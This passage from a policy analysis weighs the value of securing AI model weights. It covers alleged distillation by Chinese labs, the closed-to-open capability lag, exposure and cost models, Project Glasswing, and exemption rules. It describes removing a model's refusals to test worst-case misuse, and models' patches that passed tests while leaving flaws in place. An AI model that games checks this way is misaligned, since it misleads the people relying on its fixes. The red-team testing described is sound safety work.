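| Z.ai | No figure | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Z.ai and MiniMax both signed the Seoul commitments. If the allegations are true, they were using other signatories' models to catch up, which the security clause did not prohibit.

### The replies

Moonshot AI denies that K3 is a distilled copy. A company representative said the improvement came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture. *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that Moonshot has published the technical details and that OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret.

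Moonshot's architectural work is real, but it doesn't rule out the alleged distillation, because the company could have done both. A better architecture lets a model learn more from the same data and computing power, and distillation changes the data it learns from.

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked any actual evidence, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also pointed to how soon Chinese models follow American ones. Timing limits what Moonshot can have taken from Fable 5, which had been on sale for only 37 days when K3 came out. Training a model of K3's size from scratch takes much longer than that, so K3 must have learned most of what it knows before Fable 5 was available. But developers finish a model with a shorter stage, often called post-training, that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks.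 Five weeks could be enough to start training on a new model's outputs at that stage, and MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests that some companies have prepared for this. The timing also doesn't rule out the use of older models on the agencies' list.

The ministry's other argument was that American companies distil Chinese models too, which is at least partly true. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, a model it released in July. Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts. Abilities can therefore spread in stages. If Kimi learned from Claude, a company that trains on Kimi learns from Claude indirectly, and Anthropic can't prevent that by banning accounts.

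A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. The agencies were careful about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both would benefit if governments treated distillation as theft. But Anthropic's account of what happened on its own servers is specific and partly corroborated by other companies, so large-scale distillation probably took place. The accusers know much less about how useful it was, because Anthropic can count the questions sent from Moonshot's accounts but can't observe how Moonshot trains a model on the answers.

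### How much the outsiders gained

Amodei thinks distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. His reason, which he gave in July when setting out Anthropic's position, is that it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly presents it as one of several ways around a large and growing shortage of computing power.

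Lambert thinks distillation helps but is "not a panacea". He expects that changes to it, such as new regulation, won't determine the balance between open and closed models. He thinks the Chinese developers have plenty of talent and enough computing power to keep up on established benchmarks, and that distillation helps them concentrate on those. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that frontier models' outputs give a model an efficient start in learning to reason but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

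The volume of data doesn't settle how much these exchanges helped. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, which is a guess, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would total about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many. But a worked solution from a leading model may improve a student model far more than the same amount of text from an ordinary web page, and post-training uses much less data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small even for post-training, which makes it less likely that Claude, at least, was the core of its strategy.

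Developers who lost access would look for substitutes. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that strong open-weight models now serve as teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT. Companies can also pay people to write training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set companies back temporarily. It would hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have data from their own products. By that reasoning, Moonshot would suffer more than Alibaba.

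The outsiders might not do equally well without help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, and sees no reason to expect poorer companies to find new ones much faster. If that is right, the followers depend on the leaders in some way. But they can also learn from them by reading papers, hiring people and working out how a competitor's product must function, and neither account bans nor weight security would prevent that.

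Amodei is describing how close the Chinese developers get with distillation, while Lambert is predicting what would happen if distillation became harder. Both could be right if distillation saves a lot of money and computing power but developers could replace it within a few months. They would conflict only over how long the lag would be without distillation, which nobody has measured. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but only the accused companies could do this.

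### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test

The closest thing to a test of whether Chinese developers depend on distillation came in the autumn. American companies strengthened their defences after K3, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a new flagship model. Some people took this as proof that they had relied on distillation. Then Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October and regained much of the lost ground. A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, which also repeats Moonshot's denial, calls the model the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

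It does count against the most extreme version of that idea, because a company that could only copy would have stalled when copying became harder. It has several faults as a test of more moderate versions.

Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further post-training, so it retained whatever K3 had learned from Claude or GPT. Moonshot could also have kept using answers it collected before the defences improved.

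The defences may not have stopped distillation, either. OpenAI traced the earliest activity in the campaign it disrupted to the first week of July, too late to contribute much to K3 but early enough for K3.1 Pro. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reports that Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had turned to distilling GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. If so, they replaced the model they had lost access to with a better one. On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* was still setting out how the company planned to combine training, detection and enforcement against the practice.

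The pattern of improvement isn't enough to tell whether K3.1 Pro's gains came from distillation. The model gained most in long tasks that involve coding and software tools, and much less in physics. Anthropic said the distillers were after those coding and tool-use abilities, but almost every developer was working hardest on them in 2026, whether or not it used distillation.

A better test would need defences that demonstrably worked for about a year, long enough for Moonshot to train a successor to K3 from scratch without recent American outputs. If the lag stayed about the same, Lambert would have been right.

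### A lag measured behind locked doors

The same problem arises when people use the lag to argue against weight security. The four-to-eight-month estimate comes from a period when, as far as the public knows, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept control of their best weights. It describes how long outsiders took to catch up when they could query the leading models but couldn't copy them. Anyone who argues that protection is pointless because the lag is short assumes the lag would stay the same without protection.

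Theft could shorten the lag between closed models and their open-weight equals. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and an open-weight equal would normally follow in July. If a thief copies the weights in February and posts them online in March, the lag falls from six months to two. If the thief copies them before the release, the public might get the model on the same day as paying customers. A rival developer could instead keep the stolen weights private, train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, and publish that model in May. The lag would then be four months, and to outside observers the rival would seem to have caught up through its own work.

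Supporters of strict security can't claim the whole lag as their achievement, though. Part of it probably comes from the leaders' advantage in chips, data and staff, and would survive even if they guarded their weights badly. In principle, what weight security contributes is

L(protected) − L(unprotected)

where L is the lag under each condition. Only the first term has been observed. The second could be almost as long, if few people tried to steal the weights or the thieves kept quiet about it, or it could be close to zero.

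Weaker security might shorten the lag but could hardly lengthen it, so a signatory that lowered its floor could expect to keep at most the observed lag, assuming nothing else changed. If a company relaxes its security because the public is only six months behind, its lead may shrink to less than six months.

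## Put a value on the months that secure weights protect

Even if the lag is six months, a security floor only makes theft less likely during that time and doesn't guarantee anyone a six-month lead. Its value depends on how often thieves would otherwise succeed, how long a stolen model would stay ahead of open-weight ones, and how much harm the thief could do in that time. Nobody has measured all of these, but an example with invented numbers can show which matter most.

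### Months of exposure

Suppose that thieves succeed at a rate of r thefts a month, and that each theft gives the thief L months before an equally good open-weight model appears. Over a year, the expected number of months in which a thief has an ability that nobody can yet download is

exposure = 12rL

At r = 0.02, a developer has about a one-in-five chance of losing its weights in a given year. With a lag of eight months, its exposure is 1.92 months a year. A security floor that cuts r to 0.005 lowers this to 0.48 months, a reduction of 1.44 months. With a lag of four months, the same floor reduces exposure by half as much, 0.72 months.

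This formula assumes that the thief always finds a model with its full lead, as if the developer released a new one every day. At the other extreme, a developer releases one model and never replaces it. A thief who takes it on the first day gets L months of advantage, but one who takes it t months later gets only L − t. Over the life of the model, this adds up to

exposure = ∫₀ᴸ r(L − t) dt = rL²/2

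The floor now avoids a total of 0.48 months when the lag is eight months and 0.12 months when it is four. Halving the lag cuts the benefit to a quarter because thieves have half as long to steal the model and, if they succeed, gain half as much time on average.

Most developers are somewhere in between. If a developer releases a better model every P months, and P is shorter than the lag L, its newest model is on average P/2 months old when a thief takes it. Exposure is then 12r(L − P/2) months a year.

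A thief who takes a model before its release also gains the months until release. If the developer spends U months testing a finished model, that model's exposure rises to r(L + U)²/2. A developer that always has an unreleased model U months from release has an exposure of 12r(L + U) months a year. The table shows how much exposure the floor avoids in each case, using three months for both P and U.

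| Assumption | Avoided at a lag of 8 months | Avoided at a lag of 4 months | Share of the benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief always gets a model with its full lead | 1.44 a year | 0.72 a year | 50% |
| New model every three months | 1.17 a year | 0.45 a year | 38% |
| One model, never replaced | 0.48 in total | 0.12 in total | 25% |
| One model, finished three months before release | 0.91 in total | 0.37 in total | 40% |
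| Always an unreleased model, three months from release | 1.98 a year | 1.26 a year | 64% |

The last row is probably the closest to a leading company's situation today. In that row, the floor keeps almost two-thirds of its value when the lag halves. Faster open-weight releases don't shorten the three months before the developer's own release. If the developer never releases the model, the thief's advantage lasts until somebody else matches the model.

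The theft rate is the least certain input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, apparently not counting the leaks that RAND described. That record is compatible with a fairly high rate. If three companies each guarded a leading model for three years without a theft, which is 108 company-months, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent a month at 95 per cent confidence. That is above the higher rate in the example, and even this limit assumes that every victim noticed the theft and announced it. The true rate could also be far lower. If it is 0.5 per cent a month without the floor and the floor halves it, the benefit at a lag of eight months is only 0.24 months a year.

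### When each month does more harm

The calculation so far treats every month of a thief's advantage as equally bad. If each month causes harm h, the floor is worth h times the number of months it avoids, and a rise in h can make up for a fall in the lag L. If the lag halves, h has to double to offset it in the first row of the table, and quadruple for a single model that is never replaced.

AISI's range for the hacking lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, so its midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half. To keep the floor's value constant, the harm from a month of advantage had to rise by 45 per cent, or slightly more than double in the single-model case. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the code at major AI companies. With progress that fast, a rise of 45 per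 cent in about a year is easy to believe for hacking, but nobody can check it because there is no unit for the harm.

The harm from stolen weights could also rise suddenly as developers automate AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on a developer close to fully automating its own. The standard predicts that a model at that stage will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. A four-month lead in such a model could matter more than a year's lead in a chatbot.

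### How long defenders need

The lag also gives everyone else time to prepare for the free model. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed systems. If defenders need D months to prepare and the free model arrives after L months, they are unprepared for D − L months, or for none if D is less than L. With a six-month lag, a bank that can secure its systems in four months is ready in time, but a programme that needs three years finishes 30 months after the free model arrives.

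If a thief publishes the weights on the day the closed model is released, defenders are exposed for all D months. Preventing that theft therefore protects them for L months, or for D months if they finish first. After that, further months of secrecy are worth little for this purpose, although they may still matter to a state that wants to stay ahead.

Each protected month is one month fewer in which attackers have the ability and the public has no defence, so even a few months help against a threat that takes years to prepare for. Six months out of 36 is a small share, though. A theft makes even less difference if the thief keeps the model private, because the danger in the six protected months then comes from one thief, while in the other 30 it comes from everyone.

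The value of a partial defence depends on the field. A software patch protects users as soon as they install it, even if other programs remain unpatched, whereas a half-finished vaccine programme protects nobody.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. She proposed the idea as an alternative to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models.

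Toner accepts much of their account of the danger but thinks that keeping such models away from bad actors indefinitely would fail, because a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, gets rapidly cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it. She thinks a policy aimed at the frontier is different, because the frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few developers can reach it and a government can watch them. She compares controlling a fixed level of ability to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

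She estimates that what once needed a world-class computing cluster often needs only a laptop with a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the gap was even shorter for general ability, with models small enough for consumer graphics chips matching the frontier within a year.

Weight security still has value in her view. She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is a limited delay before an ability becomes widely available. New frontier models already stay private, with open equivalents following months or years later, and she considers this delay valuable. A security floor helps preserve it. The second is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation can start before the model exists. If a warning comes F months before release, the uncovered period falls from D − L to D − L − F. A good forecast therefore helps defenders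 as much as an equal number of months of secrecy, and it still helps if the weights are stolen.

Toner also acknowledges that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She applies her argument only to misuse by bad actors, not to competition between states at the frontier or to AI systems that escape control. In those cases, among others, stolen weights have no free substitute, so her doubts about long-term secrecy don't count against protecting weights from a rival government.

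### Why the window keeps reopening

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is a gap at all, and why a new one opens with each new ability. In their model, a developer that invests i dollars in computing gets a performance of

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts money into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so both functions rise over time. Poorer developers can then reach a given level of performance that only the richest could afford before, which the authors call the access effect. The same improvements give the richest developers more performance for their money, which is the performance effect. The leaders are therefore usually first to any new ability, dangerous ones included, and the others get it later.

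The access effect can be very strong. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leaders may still keep their lead if they increase their spending faster than everyone else, as they were doing when the paper appeared.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper, because the victim has already paid for it. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage and the publication of weights as separate ways an ability can spread. They call the time between when a dangerous ability is discovered and when malicious actors get it the "critical period". They consider this period crucial for building defences and warn developers against shortening it.

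The leaders can also use their better models to defend people, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This works less well as models approach the best possible performance on a task. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a lead in that skill is worth almost nothing. If free models come to find nearly every flaw in a program, a better closed model will add little to the program's defence, though a rich company can still run many more copies of a model.

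Pilz and colleagues disagree with Toner about abilities that strongly favour attackers. They think governments may have to stop some of these from spreading at all, while she expects long-term attempts to do so to be ineffective and a threat to freedom. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues are closer to Toner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), they argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. Both sides want defenders to use whatever time there is, and they disagree mostly about what to do when D is much longer than any lag that security could preserve.

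### What Glasswing did with seven months

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use the time that secure weights protect. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Organisations checking their own software moved fast. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), that took more than 100 developers about two months, and few software projects have that many people.

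The open-source part of the project went more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 codebases, many of them run by volunteers. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic noted that most of the reports were still recent by the industry's convention, which allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

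By 2 November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws had reached 37,966. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws had a confirmed fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's count had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the ledger had gained just 15 fixes.

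These figures make the project look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked them against Anthropic's own dashboard, which also counts repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. The dashboard showed 629 repairs out of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 per cent. In September it had shown 421, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By that count, maintainers made about 208 repairs in the two months for which the ledger shows 15. Neither count includes fixes by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

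Two days after the date of these November figures, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. For attacks of that kind, the figures therefore show how much defenders had repaired when their seven months ended. Large companies had used the time well, but about seven in eight of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still unfixed.

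Not every open report describes a dangerous flaw. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. In the September ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high in severity where maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Accurate reports can overwhelm a project as easily as bad ones. The developer pancake, who maintains the analysis tool radare2 almost alone as a hobby, received 372 reports in one night and found no false alarms in the batch.

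VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. This is some evidence against placing a high value on the protected months, but it is hard to interpret. Attackers may have ignored the flaws because easier ones were available. They may also have lacked a model that could exploit them, in which case restricting Mythos Preview was helping to prevent attacks.

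### Repairs are the bottleneck

Finding flaws now takes much less time than repairing them. In May, Anthropic wrote that human capacity to check reports and produce patches was the bottleneck, and in October it said that its own checking was the bottleneck. It has since let maintainers ask for unchecked reports in bulk, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to them. Curl responded to the large number of reports from all sources by accepting low- and medium-severity ones only in public, where attackers can also read them.

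AI could in principle also speed up the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often blocking only some of the exploits or adding code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may already be out of date. Simpler flaws are also easier to fix. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

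A patch helps only those who install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. Adding two weeks to write the patch brings the total to about three and a half months, which is just inside a four-month lag if work starts on the first day. D is far longer for a volunteer who has hundreds of reports to read first.

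In the expression D − L, cutting a month from D is worth as much as adding a month to L. Glasswing suggests that cutting D may be cheaper for open-source software. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would help however the lag develops, while a longer lag does little for a project whose maintainer has no time to use it. This weakens the case for spending more on weight security to protect open-source software. Theft could still do harm, since a thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April could have searched the same programs before anyone repaired them.

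### Why biology takes longer

Biological defence has a much longer D. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called it "a multi-year operational task in the best case" and gave Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as his example.

Software defenders can use the same model as the attackers, and a company can send a fix to its users over the internet. In biology, a better model may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If the full defence takes 36 months and the lag falls from eight months to four, the uncovered period grows from 28 months to 32, a small change relative to the total.

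Some biological defences don't take years, however. Toner, who says she isn't an expert, offers a sketch that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring, along with slower work on vaccines and antivirals. Screening is promising because it blocks a step that an attacker needs regardless of which model they have, and a government might be able to extend it within a year. D therefore differs between measures, and the protected months are worth most for those that are almost ready.

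Some of the buffer has already passed. Toner thought it began when OpenAI reported, in its documentation for Deep Research, released in early 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Counting from that warning rather than from the latest model, defenders have had well over a year. If they haven't used that time, another four months of secrecy may not achieve much without a plan for using them.

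### What protection costs

No developer appears to have published what it spends on guarding its weights, and there seems to be no public cost estimate for SL3, the level closest to the existing floors. The International AI Safety Report says only that closing security gaps would need substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, roughly estimates that full-scale facilities at SL5, the top level, would need "tens of billions in funding" in the United States. Nevo proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies. The figure covers entire data centres, which developers would have to build in some form anyway, so the extra cost of the security is smaller by an unknown amount.

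The exposure model turns a cost into a break-even point. If a floor costs C a year and lowers the theft rate by Δr, it pays for itself when each month of a thief's advantage does harm worth more than

C / (12 × Δr × L)

If $30 billion were spread evenly over ten years and a tenth of it went to security, security would cost $300 million a year. At the earlier theft rates, each month of a thief's advantage would have to cause about $210 million of harm to justify that cost if the lag were eight months, and about $420 million if it were four. If the whole sum went to security, these figures would be ten times as high.

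Attackers' budgets offer one clue to what the protected months are worth. The SL5 draft plans for operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. A state that spent that much to steal a model with an eight-month lead would presumably value each month at $125 million or more. The harm to everyone else could be much larger or smaller than the value to the thief.

Lost time could hurt a developer more than the expense. The SL5 draft puts the weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted storage devices. The draft acknowledges that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under these rules. If such restrictions delayed the signatories by a month and open developers didn't slow down, the lag would shrink by a month. Someone who mainly wants to keep the closed developers ahead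 would have to weigh that certain loss against an expected saving of 0.72 to 1.44 months a year.

Developers also have to pay much of this cost before anyone knows how long the lag will be. Buildings and secure chips take years, so the SL5 task force wants developers to prepare early so they can switch to full protection within six months, though even that is longer than some recent lags. A company that started preparing only after it had trained a dangerous model would probably finish after a free equivalent had appeared.

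Companies may also undervalue the security floor. Nevo observes that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security when its competitors don't. A shared floor removes that disadvantage among signatories, but not against non-signatories. A company could therefore be right that the floor isn't worth the expense to it, even when the public would gain.

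Two findings would show that a floor isn't worth paying for. The first is that it doesn't reduce theft. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies to stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems, using the methods of a capable state. If they obtained the weights as often at companies that met the floor as at companies that didn't, Δr would be zero and no lag would be long enough to justify the expense. The second is a lag of only a few weeks on the abilities that matter, counted from the day the developer finishes a model rather than the day it goes on sale. With a lag of half a month, the example floor would avoid only 0.09 months of exposure a year, and the $300 million would pay for itself only if each month of a thief's advantage did more than $3 billion of harm.

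## Decide when an outside release justifies a lower floor

When an outside developer publishes a model as good as one that a signatory is protecting from theft, the signatory may reasonably want to stop protecting its own. The EU Code already allows this in some cases. OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its own requirements when another developer is careless, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each tied part of their security to what other developers do. Some of these rules could let a company reduce security while a thief could still gain a lot by stealing its model.

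### Marginal risk and its baseline

Most of the rules depend on an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for assessing this in open-weight models. An analyst names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse than closed models or older tools such as web search do. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions. A study that shows a model can describe a pathogen hasn't measured marginal risk if it didn't test whether a search engine would do as well. The Frontier Model Forum sets a similar threshold, at models that are more than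 "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

For weight security, the quantity to estimate is

marginal risk of theft = R(public models + stolen model) − R(public models)

where R is the expected harm when attackers have the models in brackets. If the stolen model can't do anything dangerous that a public one can't, the difference is close to zero for most kinds of misuse.

The method goes wrong when developers compare each release only with the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule blocks any release that raises the risk by 10 per cent or more, and that each new open-weight model raises it by 5 per cent. The rule never blocks anything, yet after 14 releases the risk has almost doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). A rule that measured from the starting point would have blocked the second release, which takes the total increase to 10.25 per cent. This can happen without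 bad faith, since each developer can truthfully point to a competitor's model that is nearly as dangerous.

Fixing the baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, classes a model as dangerous in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons takes a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Under either policy, a model doesn't count as less dangerous because someone has recently released a similar one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology, but the lowest tier of its hacking scale has a moving baseline because it includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources". If those resources include open-weight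 models, the tier expands as more capable ones are released.

The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether to publish a model, but the moving one is right for deciding whether to keep guarding it. Against a fixed 2021 baseline, the theft of a model that anyone can download would look alarming, even though it would change nothing.

Lowering a security floor also needn't cause the same drift. If a signatory relaxes protection only for models that are worse than a public model at every dangerous skill, a thief who publishes one of them doesn't advance the public frontier. The drift returns if the rule also covers models that are slightly better, or better at one dangerous skill, because each theft could then raise the public level that justifies the next relaxation.

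### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to do what a well-equipped attacker would do with the larger model. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it better at dangerous work. The model practised tasks relevant to creating a biological threat while browsing the web, and trained for hacking by solving security puzzles in a coding environment.

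Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its High threshold in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but on most tests at least one of them came close. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss wouldn't substantially advance what public models could do.

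The comparison with o3 mattered more because it put gpt-oss below a threshold that didn't depend on other developers. If gpt-oss had crossed that threshold, the main argument left for publishing it would have been that other open models were similar, and that argument is vulnerable to the drift described above. The comparison with open models was cautious in one respect, since OpenAI had trained its own model for the dangerous tasks and mostly tested the others as released, which probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. However, the company was also judging a model it wanted to release.

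A signatory that wants to relax its security could run nearly the same test in reverse. It would remove the safeguards from its closed model and from the best public one, train both on the dangerous skill, and check whether the closed model still performed better. OpenAI already commits to testing for the most an attacker could get out of a model, and it treats any single test result as a lower bound on capability because people keep finding better ways to use a model.

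### The EU exemption

The EU Code has the simplest rule. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, a model is exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The outside model must already be available, so a signatory can't claim the exemption because it expects a more capable open release next month. A model that only equals the outside model isn't exempt either.

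The exemption requires a single public model to be better. This is stricter than marginal-risk reasoning requires, because an attacker can combine several models, using one to find a flaw and another to exploit it. But the exemption is much looser in another respect, because its wording doesn't specify which capabilities count or how to weigh them.

The signatory makes the comparison itself, at least at first. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and protections before putting it on the market, and keep the report up to date. The AI Office can therefore question a claim of exemption. But an outside release may come long after that first report, and the signatory has an incentive to read the wording broadly.

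### Whether Claude Fable 5 is exempt

Anthropic has signed the Code, and its Claude Fable 5 scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, the measure Raschka used to calculate how far open models trail. If Fable 5 were nevertheless better at hacking, its exemption would depend on how one reads "capabilities".

If the word means overall ability, as an index measures it, Fable 5 has been exempt since 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. It wasn't exempt during the previous 12 days, when Moonshot only sold access. Anthropic could then protect Fable 5 less, even though it is the better hacking tool, because K3.1 Pro is better at unrelated tasks.

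If the word means every ability, Fable 5 isn't exempt, but the exemption would then be pointless because hardly any model would qualify. A leading model is almost always better than its competitors at something, even if it's only a minor language or a style of writing.

A third reading is to compare only the abilities behind each systemic risk, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Fable 5 isn't exempt on this reading either, since it is better at one of them. This reading fits the purpose of the commitment, which is to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. But the wording doesn't require it, and a company could defend the first reading. The AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

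Evidence that Fable 5 is better at hacking than public models is mixed. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trailed it at building exploits. K3.1 Pro matched another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, in simulated networks, but AISI didn't test whether K3.1 Pro could build exploits. So some public models rival Anthropic's in parts of an attack, but there is no good evidence that any one of them is better than Fable 5 at every part.

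Proving inferiority takes more testing than AISI did. In its easier network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. If those were the true success rates, a tester would need about 230 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level. At roughly $42 a run, K3.1 Pro's share would cost about $10,000, far less than securing a data centre. A company that claims the exemption can therefore afford the testing, and it should have to show that the public model is clearly ahead. Epoch AI's test for a tie is too lenient for this purpose.

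Anthropic would also have to test Fable 5 without the filters on its service, because a thief would get the weights without them. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further. If further training restored that ability, tests of the model as released would underestimate what attackers can get for free, and Anthropic would have a stronger case for an exemption.

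Even with a clear exemption, Anthropic would have some reasons to guard Fable 5. The exemption would lift the duty to prevent unauthorised access as well as theft, but a free model elsewhere doesn't protect Anthropic's customers from a backdoor in Fable 5. The AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Lowering security may also save little if Fable 5 runs on the same systems as newer models that still need full protection.

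### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's rule concerns the behaviour of other developers more than the quality of their models. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't protect it comparably. High models make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and Critical models could open new ones. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

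1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The framework counts security controls as safeguards, so the clause can apply to the protection of weights. This matters a great deal for models that speed up AI research, because security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists at the High level in that category.

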